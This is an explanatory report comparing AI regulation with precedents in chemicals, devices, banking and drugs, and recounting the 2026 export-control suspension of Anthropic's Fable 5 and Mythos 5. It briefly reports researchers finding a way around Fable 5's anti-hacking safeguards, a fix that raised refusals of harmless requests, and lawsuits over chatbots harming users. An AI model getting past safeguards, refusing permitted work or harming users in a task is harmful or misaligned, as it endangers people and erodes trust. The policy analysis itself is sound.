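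The EU has now moved towards the American position. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes a regulation adopted in June 2026 that divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants in the first are equivalent to conventional ones and follow a simplified path, while the rest stay under an adapted form of the older law. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that a plant qualifies for the first category if it has a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. But plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't qualify, however small the change. The legislators combined a test of degree with a list of functions that worried them. The rules will not apply until two years after they enter into force.

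A focus on products also leaves a gap, because an agency can regulate a product only if it has authority over it. The National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) raises the question of whether every future product will fit a category that the EPA, FDA or Department of Agriculture can regulate.

### Devices that resemble earlier devices

Of these examples, US medical device law comes closest to writing the continuity argument into statute. Since 1976, manufacturers have had to give FDA evidence that a novel high-risk device is safe and effective. A device can take a shorter route, 510(k) clearance, if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that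 the difference doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

Clearing a medical device through 510(k) review takes FDA much less work than full approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a full approval. The Court also observed that the shorter review was concerned with equivalence rather than safety. A new device could be cleared as equivalent to one already on sale in 1976, even if FDA had never assessed the older device's safety.

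Small differences also accumulate when each device is compared with an earlier one. If each device exceeds its predicate by 10 per cent on some measure, the device ten steps down the line exceeds the original by about 160 per cent. The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, is a well-known example. In 2013 researchers writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* traced its ancestry back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Its maker, DePuy, obtained clearance without a clinical trial and recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had implanted ASR hips in about 93,000 people worldwide. About one in eight of the XL version needed replacing within five years.

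Manufacturers could even cite as a predicate a device that its maker had withdrawn over safety problems, unless FDA or a court had forced it off the market. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended replacing the 510(k) process with one designed to assess safety and effectiveness, but FDA kept the existing process. There is a reasonable case for a route of this kind, because requiring new trials for every slightly different thermometer would cost a great deal and protect hardly anyone.

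A company that changes its own device need not submit every change to FDA, but the agency's 2017 guidance tells it to compare the altered device with the version last cleared. Minor changes therefore add up until they justify a new submission. Each clearance resets the baseline, though, so this safeguard does little about drift across generations of devices.

### Banks on either side of a line

Banking law sets stricter rules for larger banks, so regulators don't have to decide whether a larger bank is a new kind of bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, including regular stress tests and rules on liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly). A larger bank's failure does more damage than a small one's, even if both make the same loans.

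In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank standards to $250 billion, after complaints that the lower threshold burdened ordinary regional lenders. The Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter standards to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it adopted much lighter requirements for most of them.

The parent company of Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and more than 90 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. Two days later officials decided that its collapse threatened the wider financial system and guaranteed all its deposits. The bank had been too small for the strictest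 standards to apply automatically under the 2018 threshold.

How much the higher line contributed is disputed. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, concluded that looser rules and a less assertive approach had both hindered effective supervision. Under the older liquidity rule, the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022. The new rules also phased in slowly, so the bank would not have taken its first official stress test until 2024, three years after it passed $100 billion. But supervisors already knew of many problems and had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed. A stress test might not have caught the main danger either, since the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed low interest rates.

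A bank's total assets were a fair measure of how much harm its failure would do, but a poor measure of how likely it was to fail. The likelihood depended on how the bank had invested its deposits and how quickly its customers could leave. The compute triggers in AI law also depend on a single total.

### Rules that came after accidents

Some rules that now look like settled precedent arose only because earlier law had failed. In April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a steamboat law that summer, but boats kept exploding and burning. The law required inspections but did not define a safe boiler, and it let local judges choose the inspectors, so standards varied from place to place. Congress also relied on liability, making an explosion evidence of negligence in itself.

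The fire aboard the *Henry Clay* in July 1852 killed at least 70 people, and 33 days later Congress passed a stricter law that prescribed boiler materials, pressure tests and pressure limits and required licences for pilots and engineers. Local officials still carried out the inspections. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, grossly overloaded and running on a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700 people or more. In 1871 Congress created a central inspection service with uniform qualifications for its inspectors and powers over passenger numbers. Consistent enforcement therefore began 33 years after the first statute.

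Drug law followed the same course. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Johnson* (1911) that this covered a medicine's identity and ingredients, not false claims that it could cure cancer. Sellers didn't have to show that a drug was safe. In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an established antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold it as an "elixir", which killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize it only because the name "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The 1906 law applied to the product but did almost nothing about the harm, and in 1938 Congress required evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale.

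Britain had the opposite problem with cars, which it regulated under a law written for much heavier steam engines. The 1865 law, written with engines of up to 14 tons in mind, limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. By the 1890s it also applied to cars of about a ton. Parliament raised the limit to 14 miles an hour in 1896, and some historians blame the delay for Britain losing its early lead in car-making. Legislators can overregulate a safer machine if they treat it like a more dangerous one that fits the same legal definition.

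### When precedent carried over well

Old rules worked best when the law defined a product by the feature that caused the harm. FDA could look for toxins and allergens, its main concerns, in an engineered tomato as it would in any other. Particle size affected how a chemical behaved in the lungs, but EPA's definition of a chemical left size out, so the agency needed another rule before it could find out who was making which materials.

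It also helped when someone was already checking for unexpected problems. Plant breeders' field trials did much of the checking that let FDA avoid compulsory review. The 510(k) process had no equivalent for many implants, and surgeons learned of the ASR XL's failures from patients who needed a second operation.

The choice of baseline also mattered. A regulator who compares each version with the last can approve a long series of small changes without ever examining the total. With a fixed comparison, such as the bank's total assets or the device last cleared, the regulator can at least see how much has changed overall.

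Finally, agencies needed another legal power to fall back on and the will to use it. EPA used its authority to collect information, though this took nine years. The Federal Reserve had the authority to hold Silicon Valley Bank to stricter standards but largely chose not to.

### Applying the old tests to a larger model

The successor model imagined earlier is the same assistant, built the same way with a hundred times the compute, and it turns out to help novices with a pathogen. The tests from these other fields would classify it very differently.

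| Test | What officials would compare | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular identity (EPA, 2008) | Network design and training method | Not new |
| Size-dependent property (EPA, 2017) | Abilities that come with scale and that the developer wanted | The developer reports the abilities it sought; the pathogen ability doesn't count |
| Objective characteristics (FDA, 1992) | What the model can do | Depends on whether anyone tests for the ability |
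| Technique (EU gene-editing law before the reform) | Training technique | Same treatment as its predecessor |
| Substantial equivalence (medical devices) | Intended use, and any different safety questions | Equivalent, unless someone has noticed the danger |
| Size threshold (banks) | Scale alone | Stricter rules apply once it passes the line |

Only the size threshold would reliably catch this model before anyone had tested it. But a size threshold would hardly have registered the change from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, if the guess is right that reasoning training added less than 10 per cent to GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A test of technique would have flagged o1 at once. Each approach works poorly for one of the two ways models have improved.

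The EPA row relies on chemistry's test for whether two substances are the same, and computer science has no settled equivalent for models. Grinding a powder more finely doesn't change its molecules, so it remains the same chemical. Adding one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms to ethane makes propane, which EPA counts as a different chemical. A larger neural network could reasonably be compared to either, so anyone who argues that it is the same technology is assuming the powder comparison. The larger network follows the same design as a smaller one, but it has more units and connections, and training gives it entirely different parameters.

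### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The device test relies on intended use, which is specific for a hip implant but not for a general-purpose model. A developer could accurately describe two models as the same assistant even if one can do many things the other can't. FDA's approach to food is also hard to apply to AI. Its scientists could list the toxins a potato might contain, but nobody has a comparable list for a new model, and small-scale experiments have been a poor guide to what a large model will do.

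A chemical's properties stay the same after sale, even if customers find new uses that expose more people to it. Users can add to an AI model's abilities after release, however, so a review at the time of sale covers only part of what regulators care about. A model can also be harder to recall. DePuy could stop selling its implant and the FDA can seize food, but nobody can recover every copy of a model whose parameters are public.

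Regulatory delay is also a difficulty when AI scales quickly. The EU's gene-editing rules apply only after a two-year wait. If pre-training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, it would increase 16- to 25-fold in that time. EPA took nine years to get from its first position on nanomaterials to its reporting rule, a period that would cover most of the history of large language models.

The steamboat laws improved because boilers exploded often, in public, and for reasons that inspectors could later identify. Each disaster killed many people but left the industry and Congress able to try again. Lawmakers may be able to learn from software attacks that use AI in a similar way, since victims usually find out and investigators can often reconstruct what happened. They could not learn this way from an engineered pandemic, and harms of that kind led Anderljung and colleagues to argue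 for rules that apply before release.

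## What does existing law already cover, and where does it stop?

An engineered pandemic is the hardest case for existing law, but most harm from AI is more ordinary, and much of it was illegal before language models existed. Fraud is a crime whether a person or a chatbot writes the message. General laws like this prohibit a harm or impose a duty without specifying a technology, so they apply to a new model as soon as it is released, however its developer built it.

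### Old statutes and new products

The broadest American example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In April 2023 the FTC and three other agencies declared that their powers covered automated systems, and Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

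The FTC then brought cases. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, accepted an order in 2024, but the FTC set it aside a year later under new leadership. The statute had not changed, so how far a general law reaches in practice depends a good deal on who enforces it.

Discrimination law covers both how an employer or lender treats people and the results, so it matters little whether a manager or a program made the choice. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens candidates, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. Lenders must also tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the refusal, so a lender that can't extract those reasons from a very large model can't lawfully use it for that decision.

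Sometimes an agency can cover AI by interpreting an existing law. A 1991 statute restricts phone calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count. Existing professional rules can apply to AI in a similar way. Cato points to courts that punished lawyers for filing AI-invented citations, and to a 2024 notice from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA created no new duties in the notice, but reminded firms that the existing ones still applied.

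### Chatbots in court

The law is much less settled when a chatbot's own words contribute to an injury. A plaintiff who alleges negligence has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable harm. A plaintiff who alleges product liability has to show instead that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, but first a court has to accept that a chatbot is a product and not a service or a form of speech.

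In an early ruling in May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother pursue some of her claims against Character Technologies over the death of her teenage son, who had used its chatbot app. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

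OpenAI is contesting three suits that blame ChatGPT for its part in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that ChatGPT is not legally a product, and that a chatbot's maker is not responsible when a criminal misuses facts the chatbot supplied, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

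California courts have more such cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed three in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) describes families who did not yet know in December whether the law can hold the developer responsible. In a suit covered by Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing her medication.

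A judge may reject these allegations, but none of the disputed legal points depends on how many parameters the model has or how OpenAI trained it.

### The case that this is mostly enough

Cato argues that general laws, such as bans on fraud, adapt well because they focus on the wrongdoer or the harm. A statute that names a technology can be out of date within a few years. On this view, existing law already regulates AI to some extent without an AI statute, particularly in industries with demanding rules, such as finance.

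Cato also warns that old law can reach too far. An agency may interpret its rules so broadly that useful products never appear, or a rule may rest on an assumption that is no longer true. It cites transport officials, who have had to reconsider existing regulations to make room for self-driving vehicles. To find out which rules still serve a purpose, it suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which an agency lifts some requirements for a limited time and often substitutes others.

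Much of the theory for this position comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, although they don't claim that current law is complete. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They argue that better models matter only once organisations adopt products built on them, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, partly because safety rules already apply there.

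Narayanan and Kapoor also think that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, but an email provider can filter the message and a bank can question any resulting payment. They would therefore rather make society more resilient than restrict who may build or hold powerful models.

This argument is convincing for phishing, where defences exist and each failure is survivable, but less so when defenders need time to prepare. Organisations in Project Glasswing could repair their software before attackers had the same tool because Anthropic chose to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, which none of the general laws above required.

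Sarah Barrington, a deepfake researcher at Berkeley, reaches a similar view of the law from the opposite political direction. In *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate* (2025), she argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of the "unprecedented" to escape duties that other industries accept. She writes that they describe AI as too complex and broad for product liability, warn that binding rules would stifle innovation, and turn arguments about fake content into arguments about free speech. She wants regulators to break AI into particular products, so that nuclear rules govern AI in nuclear plants and pharmaceutical rules govern AI in drug discovery.

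Cato and Barrington agree that old legal principles fit AI, but Cato uses this to argue against new AI-specific rules, while Barrington uses it to demand that companies meet standards and pay for harm. One of her examples, the Take It Down Act of 2025, also shows the limit of relying on old law. The Act extends a familiar principle, but Congress had to pass a new law to do so, covering both real and AI-generated intimate images.

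### One use at a time, and usually after the harm

Nearly all the laws described so far apply to somebody's use of a model, and they usually apply once something has gone wrong. The FTC can act against a practice that is only likely to cause injury, but it has to build a case about that particular practice and doesn't examine products in advance.

Some agencies do review products before sale, as FDA does for many medical devices, including software. But FDA's authority depends on a product's intended use, so a general chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for diagnosis or treatment can stay outside the device rules even if thousands of people ask it about their medicines. The epilepsy suit is an attempt to fill that gap through the courts after the fact. Apart from export controls, which can stop a model from reaching people abroad, no general federal law lets an agency hold back a frontier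 model until it has passed a safety review.

Americans accept this arrangement for most products because compensation and the fear of lawsuits keep harm within acceptable limits. It also suits frontier models as long as their failures resemble those of other products, but Anderljung and colleagues were worried about failures that don't resemble them.

### What carries over from single-purpose systems

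Before ChatGPT, regulators mostly dealt with AI built for one job, such as ranking job applicants or predicting whether a borrower would repay. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) examines which regulatory tools from that period still work for general-purpose models.

The audit is their clearest case of a tool that transfers badly. To test a hiring program, an auditor sets aside some past applicants whose results are known, runs the program on them and counts its errors, separately for each group of applicants if the concern is discrimination. The test has a clear target, covers the situations in which employers will use the program, and can be repeated by a second auditor. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators test general skills such as reasoning, which are often a weak guide to how well the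 model does a particular job. Customers can then change its behaviour with prompts and further training.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. A company that builds a hiring program usually knows its customer and the purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't, and courts rarely hold people liable for harm they couldn't foresee. Wang and colleagues compare this to telephone makers, who aren't liable for crimes planned by phone. Under product liability law, a supplier of parts is generally liable only if the part itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial role in building it into the final product. That rule works for a bolt in a ladder, because installing the bolt doesn't change it. But a company that trains a model further on its own data does change the part, and a court may struggle to work out which company caused the harm.

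| Regulatory tool | Single-purpose system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on a use, such as hiring or lending | Apply | Still apply whenever someone puts the model to that use |
| Audit before release | Clear task, known right answers | General skills, uncertain link to real use |
| Disclosure of data sources and deciding factors | Usually feasible | Poor fit, with billions or trillions of data points and no list of factors |
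| Liability for foreseeable harm | Developer usually knows the use | Developer may know neither the user nor the use |
| Component liability | Parts stay separate | Further training alters the part |

Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should generally regulate applications and their consequences. They support rules based on a model's technical properties, such as its size or training compute, only as a last resort, when rules on use are impractical for the risk in question. The harm must also be severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the rule's benefits must exceed its costs. They accept that catastrophic risks, possibly including biological weapons, can justify acting before release.

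Their doubts about testing models before release go a little too far. They criticise California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess whether a model could enable critical harm, because harm depends on how people use a model. That is right for a bad medical answer, but a test can show whether a model can write an exploit that takes over a system, and that ability is dangerous in almost any attacker's hands. It is also easier to show that a harm was foreseeable when the developer has tested for it. A company that added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that its model would help novices build weapons can hardly tell a court that such harm was unforeseeable. Unfortunately, this means a developer who avoids testing may have a better defence.

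Wang and colleagues distinguish systems built for one task from systems built for no particular task. GPT-4 and its successors are all in the second group. So the tools that fail for the newest models had largely failed for the older ones too, which undermines the continuity argument's assumption that existing law worked for them. But scale helped create the difference between the two groups. Wei and colleagues' survey covers the period when larger models began to do new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, and that flexibility makes the old audits hard to apply.

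### The ROSS ruling

In copyright, courts can extend an old principle to AI and still leave open how far it goes. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 practice memos, many of them using headnotes from Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are Westlaw editors' short summaries of each point of law in an opinion. Thomson Reuters sued, and ROSS argued that its copying was fair use, an exception that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

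According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, the trial court's February 2025 decision against ROSS was the first in the United States to decide a fair-use claim about AI training data. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed it on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The trial court had found that ROSS's memos copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt it, and ROSS had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw.

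ROSS pointed out that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. The court answered that this made the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Training was one step towards a product that did the same job as Westlaw, so the court gave the purpose of the copying much more weight than the technique.

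The opinion also states that ROSS's tool "was not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages rather than creating new expression. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect litigants in pending AI cases to test the limits of the reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

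A company that trains a chatbot on news articles can now argue that its model writes new text for many purposes, whereas ROSS's search engine retrieved existing text for a single purpose. A publisher can answer that the chatbot competes for the same readers. Neither argument is about scale. The chatbot is easier to distinguish because it does something different, and the court's reasons would apply unchanged if ROSS had trained a search engine a hundred times larger on the same headnotes and sold it to the same law firms.

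### Why agencies can't simply stretch their powers

Two Supreme Court decisions make it difficult for federal agencies to read a power to approve AI models into an existing statute, even if courts can extend old principles.

The Clean Air Act provision at issue in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) let EPA set emission limits for power plants using the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually taken this to mean cleaner equipment or operation at each plant, but in 2015 it set limits that relied on moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Court held that on a question of such economic and political importance, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress, a principle known as the major questions doctrine. It found no such authorisation, partly because the claimed power was new, rested on a little-used provision, and would have allowed a programme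 similar to ones Congress had repeatedly declined to enact.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) applies to smaller questions as well. For 40 years, under *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion.

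If the FTC declared it an unfair practice to release a frontier model without the agency's approval, opponents would say that the FTC had never claimed such a power under a provision dating from 1938, that the rule would govern an enormous industry, and that Congress had not acted when two senators proposed a licensing body for AI in 2023. The FTC would probably lose in court. The argument that new models are the same technology as the old ones would even help its opponents, who could ask why the agency had discovered its power only now.

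Courts are less likely to reject an agency's reading of an existing statute when the reading is modest, but they still can. The FCC's ruling on AI voices stays close to the statute's words. Even so, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial judges hearing private suits under the same statute need not follow the FCC's interpretation. An agency's authority is most secure where Congress granted it explicitly. The FTC, for example, can order companies to answer questions, and in September 2025 it used this power on seven companies that offer companion chatbots. The EPA used a similar power to find out who was making nanomaterials. But an agency that can demand information can't necessarily stop a product's release.

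### Does scale alone change the legal answer?

Scale rarely changes which of these laws applies, but it can change the result. The best example is negligence, because "reasonable care" already depends on the size of the danger. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reduced the idea to a formula. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

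where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would prevent a possible $10 billion loss. If an older model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing that loss in a year, the expected harm is $100,000, and the developer can reasonably do without the safeguard. If a larger successor raises the chance to one in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 million, and leaving out the safeguard is negligent. Nobody has had to pass a new law or decide whether the successor is a new kind of product.

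Courts seldom make this calculation explicitly, and the probabilities would be guesses. But other parts of the law are similarly flexible. A plaintiff who claims that a new model's design is defective could point to its predecessor as a safer alternative that the developer had already built. OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT supplies only factual information would also be harder to sustain for a model that tailors a plan to one user's circumstances.

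Capability gains can also make a rule less effective without changing whether it applies. Wang and colleagues suggest checking which practical obstacles each law depends on. Controls on dangerous pathogens, for example, depend on attackers needing restricted materials and a suitable laboratory. A model that only explains the biology leaves those obstacles mostly in place. If a model found a route using unrestricted materials, the regulations would remain in force but would protect much less.

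Liability is similarly weak when a developer can't pay for all the harm it might cause. If the developer in the example has only $1 billion to pay damages, its own expected cost from the larger model is $1 million a year, half the price of the safeguard. A court applying Hand's formula would still find it negligent to omit the safeguard, but a developer that considered only its own losses would leave it out.

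## What happened when the United States applied export-control law to frontier models?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to force two frontier models offline three days after their release, because officials feared how foreign military intelligence services might use them. Export-control law lets the government act before an injury occurs, whereas liability law usually applies only afterward.

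The U.S. government became concerned in April, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. By early May the White House was considering a system that would give the government first access to such models, and lawyers were asking what law would allow it.

### Could a president order vetting?

Existing law probably does not let the government make a company hand over a model, according to Ball and Frazier (2026) in *Kicking the Tires*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. They thought the strongest legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden had used in 2023 to require testing of AI models, in an order that President Trump later rescinded. The Act lets a president prioritise defence contracts, subsidise critical production and collect information from industry. Ball and Frazier read the information power as a way to inspect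 a firm's records and find weak points in supply chains, which falls far short of making a company hand over a model. They dismissed two other statutes, on economic emergencies and communications, because using them would require interpretations that courts would probably reject.

Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary test instead. Developers would give new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests leading models, two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious danger to computer networks, the federal cybersecurity agency could draw on an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. Ball and Frazier weren't sure companies would agree, but thought developers had good reason to, since none would want to have skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks.

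Their shortlist of statutes left out export control, which the administration used five weeks later.

### From a voluntary order to a worldwide shutdown

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how able a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that this part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

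Some people involved had wanted compulsory review. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, who kept his influence after leaving the White House, secured the voluntary version and the 30-day limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary scheme could fall short if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or 30 days was too short to find the danger.

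On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

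At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

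Anthropic and the administration describe the cause differently. Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the problem narrow and complains that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models, and all of them, including some much weaker than Fable 5, could reproduce the most serious result in the report. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's position was that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Lutnick's letter was based on the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

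Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which led some observers to suspect that officials had singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon dispute is being litigated separately. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* covers an August ruling in the company's favour, while Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes a split appeals panel siding with the Pentagon. Neither ruling settles whether the June letter was lawful.

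More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily. Access then returned in stages.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Selected security partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence; Anthropic shuts both down | No customers | No customers |
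| 26 June | Lutnick exempts a list of organisations | No customers | Listed organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the requirement | The public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding more |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but he kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warning of serious new ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic restored access to its models by negotiating with the Commerce Department, which exempted some users and then everyone.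 Nothing in the public record suggests that the department ever granted a licence.

### The legal machinery

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of "dual-use" technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

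These rules have long covered transfers of information as well as shipments of goods. Emailing a controlled technical file to a customer abroad is an export. So is showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which the regulations call a "deemed export". If a French engineer in Boston studies the plans of a controlled machine, the law treats this as sending the plans to France. Lutnick's letter relied on this idea to cover foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

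BIS normally publishes its controls as general rules, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular kind of transaction needs a licence. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a wider rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore treats the tool as familiar but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because such letters usually concern particular buyers and this one concerned every foreigner in the world.

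Lutnick cited two powers. The first, a section of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second, in the regulations, applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

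The regulation on military intelligence fits the worry about China and Russia reasonably well, but it gives much less support for blocking a hospital in Denmark or a law firm in Toronto. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for turning that fear into a worldwide requirement. Commerce might answer that users can hide where they are and whom they work for, so a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. Any online service has this problem, but BIS has tolerated it for other software.

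### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract. Her question goes to a data centre, where the model computes an answer and sends back text. She never sees the model's parameters, which stay in the data centre. It is not obvious what, if anything, Anthropic has exported.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it said that potential access to technology is not a release, because access alone doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. According to Mayer Brown, it took the same view of remote access to software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies still rely on. The Remote Access Security Act, a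 bill now before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access. There would be little need for the bill if BIS already had that power.

Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign rival could use the answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories systematically question its models to copy their abilities. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, letting a rival ask questions starts to look like handing over the technology.

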